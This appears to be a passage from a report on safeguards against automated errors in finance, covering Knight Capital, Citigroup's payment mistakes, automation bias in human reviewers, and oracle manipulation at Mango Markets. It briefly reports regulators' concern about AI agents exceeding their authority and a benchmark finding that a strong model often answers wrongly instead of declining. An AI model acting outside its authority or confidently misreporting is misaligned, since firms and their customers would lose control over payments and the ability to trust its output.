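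Each child order looked normal on its own. The average trade was for about 100 shares, so a limit on order size would probably have caught nothing. The total position should have triggered an alert. Trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to an unfilled customer order went into a holding account with a $2 million position limit, but no software enforced it. Knight's unwanted positions eventually came to about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit.

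Senior staff saw positions building up in this account when the market opened. Their monitoring screen didn't show the limits or generate alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly work out the source of the positions. The screen wasn't linked to the systems that sent orders, so exceeding a limit didn't stop the orders. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but it hadn't applied one to the whole firm.

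The technology team then looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This caused incoming orders to activate Power Peg on those servers too, although undoing the most recent change is usually a sensible response. The team could have disconnected the router from the market without diagnosing the fault, and the SEC criticised Knight for giving its staff no clear guidance on when to do that.

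### What the market access rule requires

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and it had been in force for about a year. It applies to brokers that can send orders to an exchange or similar trading system, or that let customers do so. The text in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires controls reasonably designed to reject several kinds of order before they reach the market:

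- orders that would take a customer or the broker itself past a credit or capital threshold set in advance
- orders whose price or size is outside set parameters, either singly or over a short period
- orders that appear to be duplicates
- orders that don't meet legal requirements that apply before entry, or that involve securities the customer may not trade

The financial controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a hedge fund that trades through a broker's connection can't set its own ceiling. The rule lets a broker delegate certain legal checks by written contract to a customer that is also a registered broker, but the first broker remains responsible. Each broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

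The SEC found that Knight had several checks before orders reached the router but too few after that point. Knight didn't compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it, a check that would have exposed the problem almost immediately. It also had no firm-wide capital threshold that automatically blocked orders. Its price control, set at 9.5% from the best available quote, didn't cover orders that arrived before the opening and were meant for the opening auction, which included all 212 orders.

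Knight had also reviewed its controls without finding the gap. Its compliance staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive was then supposed to certify that the controls complied with the rule, but signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply, and didn't notice the difference. A supporting report signed by eight senior employees had a similar error. These mistakes are a reason for some caution about relying on an attestor's signature.

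Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The penalty was tiny compared with the trading loss, so the rule is useful mainly because it makes firms install controls beforehand. Some firms still do this badly. *Market Access Rule*, from the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, FINRA, lists firms that left some types of order out of their price checks, relied on vendors' controls without understanding them, or set unreasonable capital thresholds, which can leave a firm with a hard limit too high to stop anything.

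### Cancelling every order at once

European rules add a stop switch, called "kill functionality". Under *Resilience of Trading Systems*, part of the EU standard for algorithmic trading that the UK has kept in its own law, an investment firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately on every venue it is connected to. It must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Knight's staff could have used that information when trying to trace the positions in the holding account. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) calls the function essential for managing risk and keeping markets orderly.

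The function cancels only orders that haven't yet traded. Knight's 4 million completed trades would have stood. A faulty router that is still running can also replace cancelled orders with new ones, so a firm has to shut off the source of the orders too. If Knight's loss built up at an even rate, shutting off the router after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $50 million.

Automatic limits work without anyone deciding to press a button. *Pre-trade controls on order entry*, another article of the same standard, requires firms to have price collars, maximum order values, maximum order volumes and a maximum number of messages. Knight's router was sending orders of normal size at an extremely high rate, so the message limit would probably have been the most useful. The standard, the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), also requires firms to have clear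 methods for developing and testing an algorithm before they deploy or substantially update it. The Knight case shows why testing alone isn't enough, since the new code worked on all seven servers that had it.

### A wrong record can pass every trading check

Both sets of rules deal with orders, and most corporate-action payments don't involve one. When the custodian credits the fund with 30,000 Harrow Mills shares instead of 20,000, it only changes an entry in its books. When payment software uses the wrong record date and sends a $10,000 dividend to the buyer of the shares, nothing goes to an exchange. The market access rule and the European stop switch don't apply in either case, though custodians have other legal duties to look after customers' assets.

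The fund's sale of all 30,000 shares does involve an order, but the checks would probably let it through. The order is worth about $1.2 million, which is normal for a fund, its price is close to the market's, and it isn't a duplicate. As far as the broker can tell, the fund owns the shares.

The rules on short selling, which the SEC also found Knight had violated, seem better suited to the problem. When a seller doesn't own the shares, brokers have to label the order as short and have reasonable grounds to believe that they can borrow the shares in time for delivery. A third of the fund's order is for shares that don't exist, so it should get this extra scrutiny. But the broker would label the whole order as an ordinary sale, because the check relies on the custodian's record, which wrongly shows a holding of 30,000.

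Trading controls become relevant when a record causes software to trade, as in a smaller accident at Knight in October 2011. The firm had used test data in a weekend disaster recovery exercise, and on Monday morning one of its desks was still generating automatic quotes from it. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The software apparently worked as designed but with false inputs, much as it would with a badly extracted announcement. Knight restricted the system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade and added the test data to a checklist. According to the SEC, the firm didn't consider whether its controls could prevent erroneous orders from other systems or for other reasons.

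The same could happen to a trading program that misses the Harrow Mills split and starts buying because the shares look cheap. A price collar would block bids near $80, but not bids at the market price of $40. The program would keep buying until it reached a limit on its total position, which would cap the firm's potential loss but wouldn't correct the mistaken valuation.

### What regulators have said about language models and agents

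Most of the binding rules on US brokers' use of language models are general rules that already existed. *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* reports FINRA's position that its existing rules on supervision, communications and record-keeping cover generative AI. If a firm uses generative AI to supervise its business, its procedures must account for the model's reliability and accuracy. FINRA's publications on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little or no human involvement, have a weaker legal status than its rules. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, a FINRA executive, lists risks such as agents exceeding their authority and reasoning that is hard to trace. The article carries a disclaimer that it creates no new requirements and does not relieve firms of existing ones.

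"Summarization and Information Extraction" is the top use of generative AI among FINRA member firms, according to a FINRA release carried by Business Wire. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA recommended that firms log prompts and outputs, track which model version they used and when, and have people regularly check for errors, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). These practices would make it much easier to find every record affected by a faulty model. But logging doesn't delay a payment, and a periodic human check may happen after the payment has gone through.

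FINRA's next report, published on 7 December 2026, goes further by suggesting that firms give agents narrow access to systems and keep them out of trading, payment and account-modification systems altogether. It also suggests detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut an agent down. A quarter of member firms have now told FINRA that they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026).

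A firm could follow this advice exactly and still settle without human review. Suppose a language model can read press releases and write records to a database, but has no access to the payment system. If that system automatically pays on every new record, the model's output effectively determines who gets money and how much. Restricting what a model can log in to is a sensible defence against an agent that acts outside its task, but it does little about a model that gets a date wrong while doing its task. To guard against such errors, the firm would also have to control which records its payment software accepts, for example by requiring a "confirmed" status like the one in Chainlink's second trial.

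The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines specifically for AI on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies. According to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), firms should assign clear responsibility for AI risks and manage them in proportion to how serious they are. The guidelines are supervisory expectations rather than legislation. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* gives October 2027 as the start date for the parts on oversight and risk management, and October 2028 for the controls over a system's life cycle.

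CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that, under the guidelines, firms are accountable for AI in the services they deliver, even if another company developed or operates it. A Singapore custodian that paid out on a vendor's wrongly extracted ratio therefore couldn't satisfy MAS by blaming the vendor. Who compensates the fund would still depend on contracts and the courts.

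MAS has been less definite about agents. In July, it joined financial and technology companies in publishing a white paper on safeguards that operate while an agent is running. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, the paper's premise is that agents increasingly act too fast for people to intervene, so software has to keep them within limits the firm has already set. This reasoning resembles that behind the market access rule but applies to more actions than placing orders. The paper is a proposal, though, and Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, reports that MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on agents would be useful.

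The UK has so far relied on general rules. The FCA said in 2025 that it didn't plan extra regulations for AI and would use its existing framework.

### Does the EU AI Act cover corporate actions?

The EU's AI Act is binding, and it places its most detailed duties, such as human oversight, record-keeping and accuracy requirements, on systems it classifies as high-risk. Adam Cottingham of SmartStream told Choudhary that "Most asset-servicing AI sits outside the high-risk regime". SmartStream sells such software and so has an interest in the claim, but the Act's list of high-risk uses supports it. The main financial uses on the list are assessing individuals' creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance, neither of which covers a program that reads dividend notices.

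Some borderline uses could be exceptions. If a broker used the same model to judge whether an individual customer was creditworthy enough to borrow against their shares, that use might well be high-risk. The classification depends on what the system is for, so a firm can't classify a model once and then use it for everything.

Most of the Act's duties for the listed high-risk uses were originally due to begin in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. The date doesn't affect software that isn't on the list.

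Cottingham's claim is therefore probably right, but it doesn't mean that unattended settlement is low-risk in the everyday sense. The list concentrates on decisions that can affect people's safety or fundamental rights, and doesn't rank systems by how much money they could misdirect. A model that helps decide on one person's small loan can be high-risk under the Act, while a model whose records trigger billions in dividends is not. A European custodian is more likely to find relevant obligations in general rules on financial firms' technology, such as the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has required firms since January 2025 to test their systems and report major incidents, whether or not AI is involved.

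### What limits and stop switches catch

Hard limits are good at catching errors that are unusually large, fast or repetitive. The table compares four errors, assuming that each firm sets its limits at several times its normal activity.

| Error | Limit on each order or payment | Limit on the total | Limit on number or speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight's repeated orders | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it |
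| Bithumb's prizes of 2,000 bitcoin | Catches it | Catches it | Probably misses it |
| Three-for-one credit to one fund | Probably misses it | Probably misses it | Misses it |
| Dividend of $0.52 instead of $0.25 | Misses it | Probably misses it | Misses it |

The wrong dividend is hardest to stop when a custodian spreads it over many accounts. Suppose the custodian holds 8 million Harrow Mills shares for 40,000 customers, or 200 shares each on average. The average customer should receive $50 but gets $104, and the custodian pays out $4.16 million instead of $2 million. These payments would fall well below limits of $10,000 per payment and $50 million per day. The software makes 40,000 payments in a few minutes, which is normal on a dividend day. Each customer is paid only once, so a check for duplicates finds nothing.

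A stop switch wouldn't help much either. Knight's staff could see within minutes that something was badly wrong, even if they didn't know what. In the dividend case, the first sign of trouble might be a customer's question a week later, so nobody would have a reason to use the switch before then. The custodian would then have to recover an average of $54 from each of 40,000 people, some of whom will have withdrawn the money. It may decide that the smaller amounts aren't worth pursuing.

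Lower limits would catch more of these errors but would also stop more legitimate payments. Comparing the cash received with the cash about to be credited works better because it sets a separate limit for each event, whether the event affects one account or 40,000. It would hold the extra $2.16 million without delaying any other company's dividend. Knight needed the same kind of limit. A cap equal to the size of each customer's order would have stopped its router once it had filled the first order.

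## Three Citigroup errors and what human reviewers catch

Human review doesn't always stop errors, though it is the obvious remedy for a system like Knight Capital's, whose router sent orders that nobody had to approve. Banks have a standard form of review called maker-checker, in which one employee enters a transaction and another approves it. Between 2020 and 2024, people at Citigroup had a chance to stop three enormous errors, and each time they let the transaction through.

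### Revlon: three people with the same wrong idea

On 11 August 2020, Citibank, part of Citigroup, meant to pay $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but it also sent them $894 million of its own money, the entire outstanding principal of a loan not due for another three years. The Second Circuit appeals court's opinion in *Citibank, N.A. v. Brigade Capital Management, LP* (2022) explains how this happened.

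Citibank collected Revlon's payments and passed them on to the lenders. Five lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for a newer one, and Revlon decided to pay everyone the interest that had built up. The easiest and perhaps only way to pay just the interest in Citibank's software was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. Staff then had to redirect the principal to an internal "wash account" so that it never left the bank.

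The software sent every payment out by wire unless someone overrode the default. To override it, staff following the bank's manual had to tick three boxes, labelled FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL, and enter the wash account's number for each. The maker ticked only PRINCIPAL. Citibank's procedure required two more people to review the transaction, a checker and then a senior manager. Both believed, as the maker did, that PRINCIPAL was enough. The manager replied, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash."

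The software then warned the checker that funds would leave the bank, but didn't state the amount. The interest was supposed to leave the bank, so the checker clicked "yes". That evening, the maker sent round screenshots showing $894 million under "Amount Paid" and took that figure to be the internal transfer.

The three approvers shared a mistaken belief about the boxes, much as three language models can misread the same ambiguous sentence. A fourth approver with that belief would not have caught the error. Comparing the incoming and outgoing amounts would have worked better, since Revlon had sent only enough for the interest and Citibank was about to pay out more than 100 times as much.

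The checker discovered the error at about nine the next morning while reconciling the previous day's payments. The same person had approved the transaction the evening before, so carelessness is a poor explanation for missing it then. The reconciliation showed where the money had gone, while the approval screen had shown settings that the checker misunderstood. Even after the discovery, staff initially thought the software had malfunctioned.

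### When the recipient of a mistaken payment can keep it

Citibank asked for the principal back that afternoon. Managers acting for about 200 lenders returned $385 million, but ten managers acting for another 126 lenders refused to return about $500 million. Revlon was deeply insolvent and its loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, so these lenders had been repaid in full on a debt they could otherwise have sold only at a large loss.

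New York law normally requires people to return money they received by mistake, unless they have changed their position so much in reliance on it that repayment would be unjust. The lenders invoked an exception called discharge for value, which lets a creditor keep a mistaken payment of a debt if the creditor didn't mislead the payer and had no notice of the mistake.

New York's highest court had adopted this exception in 1991. A company that owed nearly $2 million to a lender, Banque Worms, told its own bank to pay, then changed its mind, but the bank paid anyway. The court let Banque Worms keep the money, partly because it wanted recipients of wire transfers to be able to treat them as final.

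In 2021, a trial judge ruled that Revlon's lenders could keep the money Citibank had sent them by mistake, because they had received exactly what they were owed and had no notice of the error. The Second Circuit set the judgment aside in September 2022. It found that the lenders weren't yet entitled to the money because the loan wasn't due, and that they had received warning signs that would have led a prudent investor to ask questions. Their contract entitled them to advance notice of an early repayment, but they received none before an apparently insolvent company repaid them in full. None of the lenders' ten managers asked Citibank or Revlon about the payment, and six hadn't noticed the extra money until Citibank told them.

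All ten agreed to return the money that December, according to Insurance Journal's *Citi, Revlon Lenders Reach Deal Over $500M Accidental Payment* (2022). Bloomberg's *Citigroup’s $900 Million Revlon Blunder Ends With a Dismissal After Bank’s Victory* puts the amount at $504 million. Citibank recovered it largely because it could identify every recipient and a judge had quickly ordered them not to move the funds. A sender could not be certain of either if the recipient were an anonymous holder of blockchain tokens.

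The law treats some extraction errors differently from others. If a custodian pays Harrow Mills shareholders $0.52 a share instead of $0.25, the extra $0.27 doesn't repay any debt, so discharge for value wouldn't protect them. They would normally have to return it, although some might argue that they had already spent it in good faith.

A language model might read a genuine invoice correctly but miss a later email telling the bank not to pay it. The supplier is owed the money and has no reason to suspect a mistake. This is very close to the Banque Worms case, so the supplier could probably keep the payment under New York law. Plausible errors are therefore harder to reverse as well as harder to notice, because they give the recipient less reason to question the payment.

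### London: 711 warnings and an "OK" button

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares. The order screen had separate fields for the basket's value and the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. The errors at Samsung Securities and Bithumb also involved entering the right number in the wrong unit.

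The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains why the mistake was hard to see. The trader checked a field that normally showed the basket's total value. That morning, a data feed was unavailable and the software used −1 as the index price, so the field showed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the Bank of England's banking supervisor, 65 of the 711 were hard blocks that the trader couldn't override. The rest were soft warnings, which the trader dismissed all at once with one button, without scrolling through the list. One soft warning, about the basket's total value, might have helped, but without market data it showed only that the value could not be found. A final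 box gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of orders before that last click. Further controls rejected $7 billion more, and others suspended $163 billion after selling began. The trading program was spreading its orders over the day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion of shares when the trader cancelled the rest, 14 minutes after entering the basket. One index of European shares fell just over 4% in the first five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

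The staff responsible for monitoring did little better than the trader had at the order screen. One desk, which was covering for colleagues on leave, didn't act on 284 alerts about large orders while it was phoning other desks and checking the news to find out why the market had fallen. A second team's system filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders and followed it up four hours later.

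The trader found the mistake on a different screen, which showed the desk's overall position. The desk appeared there as having sold $800 million more than it held, and that figure was growing quickly. The screen should have shown holdings of about $1.1 billion.

Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the total value of a basket since 2013, but the bank had never extended it to London. The FCA concluded that such a limit would have cancelled the entire order. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after 30% discounts for settling. The PRA said it had repeatedly warned the firm about its trading controls. In their notices, both regulators put much more weight on the missing limits and the badly designed pop-up than on the trader's typing.

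### The $81 trillion credit

In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Gandel and Franklin (2025), in *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’*, report that a sanctions filter had stopped four small payments to an account in Brazil. The bank cleared them, but they remained stuck in its system. The technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen, where the amount field was prefilled with 15 zeros. The employee should have deleted the zeros but didn't.

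A second official checked the transaction and approved it for processing at the start of the next business day. Ninety minutes after it was posted, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. Citigroup reversed the entry several hours later, and no money left the bank.

*Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025) reports Citigroup's statement that nobody could have executed a payment of that size and that its other controls would have stopped any funds from leaving. That is easy to believe of $81 trillion, but a smaller mistake on the same screen might have been more likely to go through. Gandel and Franklin also report that Citigroup had ten near misses of $1 billion or more that year, down from 13 the year before. In a near miss, the bank processes the wrong amount but can recover the money.

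In all three cases, the people who approved the transaction looked at an entry, while the person who found the error looked at a result: a list of outgoing payments, a trading position or an account balance. In two cases, the person who found the error had also approved the transaction. This suggests a bank can improve its checks considerably without hiring better checkers. These three famous errors are a biased sample, though, because the mistakes that Citigroup's approvers catch don't appear in newspapers or court opinions. Controlled experiments can measure how often people catch or miss mistakes.

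### People watching a machine that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid when available evidence contradicts it, or to overlook a problem because the aid hasn't flagged it. Skitka measured both in an experiment with 80 students, described in *Automation*, a report for NASA. The students had to track a target on a simulated flight display with a joystick, and press buttons when gauges entered a red zone or their aircraft passed a point on a map.

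Half the students had an aid that showed them which button to press. Across 100 events, it gave no instruction for six and the wrong instruction for another six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 (3%) of the six events the aid didn't mention, while those with it missed 2.44 (41%). When the aid gave wrong instructions, students followed them 65% of the time, and only one student never did. Students underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%, but still didn't check it reliably.

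Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. A firm using a language model could likewise make fewer errors in total while its staff became much worse at noticing the ones that remained. Whether the firm would be better off depends on how much those remaining errors cost.

A second person doesn't necessarily help. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss problems that an automated aid hadn't mentioned and to follow its wrong instructions. Training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss problems. That is discouraging for record review, because when the model leaves out a field, there is no suspicious value for a reviewer to notice.

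Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots in airline-style flight scenarios and found that telling them they would be accountable for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

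More recent evidence comes from medicine. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included evaluating its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, but the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations shown to half the doctors. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the bad advice lowered scores on the other three by about 23 percentage points on average.

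Diagnosing a patient is harder than comparing a payment date with a press release, so clerks might do better than these doctors. But errors would be much rarer in the records a clerk checks. Half the recommendations that one group of doctors saw were wrong, whereas a good extraction model might produce one wrong record in 100.

### Why rare errors are easier to miss

People are worse at finding things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with a simulated baggage-screening task. Volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the bags contained one, but 30% when only one bag in 100 did. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer, and that radiologists have missed as many as 30% in some studies.

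*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that the effect occurs in trained radiologists, airport security officers and drivers looking for hazards, as well as in laboratory volunteers, who have little reason to care about imaginary bags. Breast cancer screening is a particularly hard case. About three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America have the disease, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

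Boredom seems to be part of the reason. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of the rare targets to drifting attention.

Checking a record differs from searching a cluttered image because the reviewer already knows where the ratio and dates should be. But a reviewer who has just found 300 correct dates in a row has much the same reason to stop looking closely as someone searching an image. A more accurate model makes this worse, since it leaves fewer errors to find. The total number of bad payments can still fall, but the firm shouldn't assume that its reviewers will catch the same proportion of errors as before.

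Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including having two people search together and forcing people to respond more slowly. Only one increased detection. It inserted bursts of trials in which targets were common and gave people feedback on them, but it also made people report more targets that weren't there.

### Reviewing only the records that a model doubts

If reviewers have limited attention and errors are rare, it makes sense to give them fewer records with a higher share of errors. A firm can have software flag the records with the lowest confidence scores, send those to a person and pay on the rest without review.

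Suppose a custodian processes 2,000 records, of which 20 are wrong. The software flags 200 records, including 12 of the wrong ones. Reviewers catch 80% of the errors among the flagged records, where about one in 17 is wrong. If they had to review all 2,000, where one in 100 is wrong, they would catch only 60%. These figures are assumptions, but they fit the pattern that the experiments on rare targets suggest.

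| | Records reviewed | Errors among them | Errors caught | Errors paid out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged records only | 200 | 12 | 9.6 | 10.4 |
| All records | 2,000 | 20 | 12 | 8 |

Reviewing every record catches 2.4 more errors than reviewing only the flagged ones, but takes ten times the work. When the firm reviews only flagged records, it misses eight of the 20 errors because they are in records nobody looks at. Even perfect reviewers would catch only the other 12, so once the reviewers are fairly good, the firm gains more from better flags than from better reviewers. If the flagged records contained 15 of the errors, reviewing them would catch as many as reviewing everything.

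The flags depend on the language model signaling doubt, which it doesn't always do. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models, often gave wrong answers instead of declining to answer. On the firm's AA-Omniscience test, at maximum effort, it did so on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. Those questions tested the model's own knowledge, and reading a ratio from a press release is easier, so the result isn't an estimate of how often the model would fail to flag an extraction error. But it shows that a very capable model can still give an answer when it should decline.

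Suppose records were flagged only when the model's output expressed doubt, and it gave a confident answer on 59% of the 20 wrong records. Only about eight errors would reach a reviewer, who would catch between six and seven. The other 12 would be paid without review.

A custodian could flag events without relying on the model's assessment of its own work. It could use rule-based checks like those Jin and colleagues tested at OCBC. It could also flag any event where the exchange's notice differs from the company's website, any first dividend from a new issuer, and any payment above a certain size.

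Reviewing a random sample of unflagged records would also be prudent. In the example, a daily sample of 100 of the 1,800 unflagged records would contain 0.4 errors on average, so reviewers would probably find none on a given day. Over 20 days, the samples would include about nine errors, and reviewers who caught 60% of them would find five. The firm would then know that its flags miss some errors, but the sampling would not stop most of the erroneous payments.

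### Four ways to improve a review

The most convincing evidence is for independent re-entry, in which a second person enters the values from the original without seeing the first person's entries, and software compares the two sets. Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 students to enter data once, to enter it and check it by eye, or to enter it twice. Checking by eye left about 30 times as many errors as double entry and wasn't significantly better than no check. Approving a record that a language model has filled in is much closer to checking by eye than to double entry.

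Re-entry would probably have caught the London error, because a second trader would be unlikely to put the amount in the same wrong field. It wouldn't have caught the Revlon error if the second person had also thought one box was enough. For corporate actions, a reviewer could re-enter just the ratio, the dates and the amount per share, which would take much less time than re-entering the whole record.

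A reviewer also needs to see the source passage, because without it they can only judge whether the value looks plausible. Seeing the source may not be enough, though, since Skitka's students followed the wrong instructions even with perfectly accurate gauges in front of them.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) studied this with 80 people checking factual claims. People who read a model's explanation worked faster than those who read search results and were about as accurate overall, but they relied on the explanation too much when it was wrong. Showing both the explanation and the search results was no better than showing the search results alone. A sensible design would therefore show the reviewer the passage first and reveal the model's value only after the reviewer has entered their own.

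The evidence for planting test errors among the real records is mixed. Wolfe's bursts of frequent targets helped but also led to more false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test images didn't improve detection over having two people screen. A false alarm in record review usually takes only a few minutes and a second look to resolve, so the method may suit custodians better than hospitals.

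Even if planted errors don't make reviewers more attentive, they let a firm measure the share of errors its reviewers catch, which it has no other easy way to know. If a firm plants 50 wrong records over a month and its reviewers find 30, the catch rate is around 60%. The test records must never be able to reach the payment system, as Knight's 2011 accident with leftover test data shows.

Holding unusually large wires until the next day's reconciliation could have given Citibank enough time to cancel the Revlon transfer, since the checker found the error about 15 hours after approving it. However, the reconciliation would have had to include the held payments, because the checker noticed the error from the missing money. In London, a 15-minute delay before the first sale would have achieved very little on its own, because the trader noticed the error from the change in the desk's position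 once sales had begun.

A delay therefore needs a specific comparison, such as the outgoing total against the cash received. Slowing the reviewer down is a different remedy, and it was one of those that failed in Wolfe's experiments.

### Should people review records routinely?

The first argument against routine review is the time it takes. At two minutes each, reviewing 2,000 records takes 67 hours, while reviewing only the 200 flagged ones takes less than seven. Prices also move and settlement deadlines approach during the review. Citigroup concluded from the $81 trillion error that it should continue "eliminating manual processes and automating controls", and the facts support that conclusion to some extent. An employee made the error while typing in data by hand after the automated route had failed.

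Human review can also be unfair to reviewers if a firm holds them responsible for errors they have no realistic chance of catching. An employee who has to confirm 1,000 records a day, on a screen that doesn't show the source, will eventually approve a bad one. The firm can then call it human error, as Citigroup did with the Revlon payment. An attestor who signs records for a whole market could end up in the same position.

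Whether full review is worth its cost depends on how expensive the errors are. In the example, reviewing everything takes 60 extra hours and catches 2.4 more errors. If staff time costs $60 an hour, that is $3,600, or $1,500 for each additional error caught. The wrong record date in the Harrow Mills dividend misdirected $10,000, and the wrong split ratio cost the custodian $400,000. Full review would easily pay for itself if errors like these were typical, but not if most errors were minor and easy to reverse. Comparing totals automatically might catch the expensive ones for far less.

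Delay matters less for corporate actions than for trading. Companies usually announce dividends and splits days or weeks before they pay, so a record can wait an afternoon without holding anything up. Exceptions include corrections made on the payment date and smart contracts that pay as soon as they receive the data.

The objection about blame seems right to me as a criticism of how firms often use reviewers, but it doesn't follow that firms should remove them. They could give reviewers fewer records, the original documents and the authority to stop a payment without having to prove it is wrong. The employee who noticed the problem with Citigroup's account balances was also part of a manual process. Automating the data entry that caused the $81 trillion error would be an improvement, but the bank would still need a person or independent software to notice when the balances made no sense.

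## Blockchain lending and manipulated price feeds: Mango Markets and later cases

On a blockchain lending platform, a smart contract accepts collateral, lends against it and lets others take it when its value falls too far, using the price its oracle supplies. The platform has no payments clerk who might notice that a balance makes no sense.

### How a price decides a loan

Suppose Harrow Mills shares exist as blockchain tokens worth $80 each, before the split. A borrower deposits 500 tokens, worth $40,000, in a lending contract. The contract lends up to 70% of the collateral's value, or $28,000, and the borrower takes $24,000. If the debt ever exceeds 80% of the collateral's value, anyone may repay part of it and take some of the collateral at a discount. This is called liquidation, and bots usually do it within seconds. The price at which it starts is:

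24,000 ÷ (500 × 0.80) = $60

At a token price just below $60, a liquidator might repay $12,000 and receive about 210 tokens, worth $12,600. The borrower loses $600, and the lenders are safe because the remaining 290 tokens easily cover the other $12,000 of debt.

If the oracle reports $60 when the tokens are worth $80, the liquidator gets $16,800 of tokens for $12,000, and the borrower loses $4,800. If it reports $800, the contract will lend up to $280,000 against tokens worth $40,000. A borrower could keep the money and never repay it, leaving the lenders with up to $240,000 of bad debt (loans the collateral doesn't cover).

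Even a correct price can trigger a wrongful liquidation. On 17 May, Harrow Mills shares start trading at $40 because of the split, but the extra shares don't arrive until 18 May. If the contract still counts 500 tokens, it values the collateral at $20,000 and allows liquidation, although the borrower has lost nothing. The contract therefore needs a correct record of the split as well as a correct price.

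### Mango Markets: an accurate report of a distorted price

In October 2022, the trader Avraham Eisenberg drove up the price of MNGO, the thinly traded token of a blockchain trading and lending platform called Mango Markets. The oracle reported the higher price accurately. Mango's contracts valued Eisenberg's holdings at that price and lent him about $110 million of other users' cryptocurrency against them. *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026) puts the loss at $116 million and attributes it to manipulation on exchanges "reflected in oracle data". A valid proof of where the price came from would not have prevented the loss.

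Eisenberg returned about $67 million after holders of Mango's token voted for a deal that let him keep the rest. The deal didn't bind prosecutors, and in April 2024 a New York jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud, rejecting his argument that he had used a legal trading strategy.

Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three verdicts in May 2025. He vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the charges in the wrong district. This left the Justice Department to decide whether to prosecute those charges again, as Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) noted. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because the evidence didn't show any false statement to Mango. The platform had no terms of service, and nothing at trial showed that its "borrow" function obliged anyone to repay.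 It also valued the collateral automatically, so Eisenberg hadn't misstated its value.

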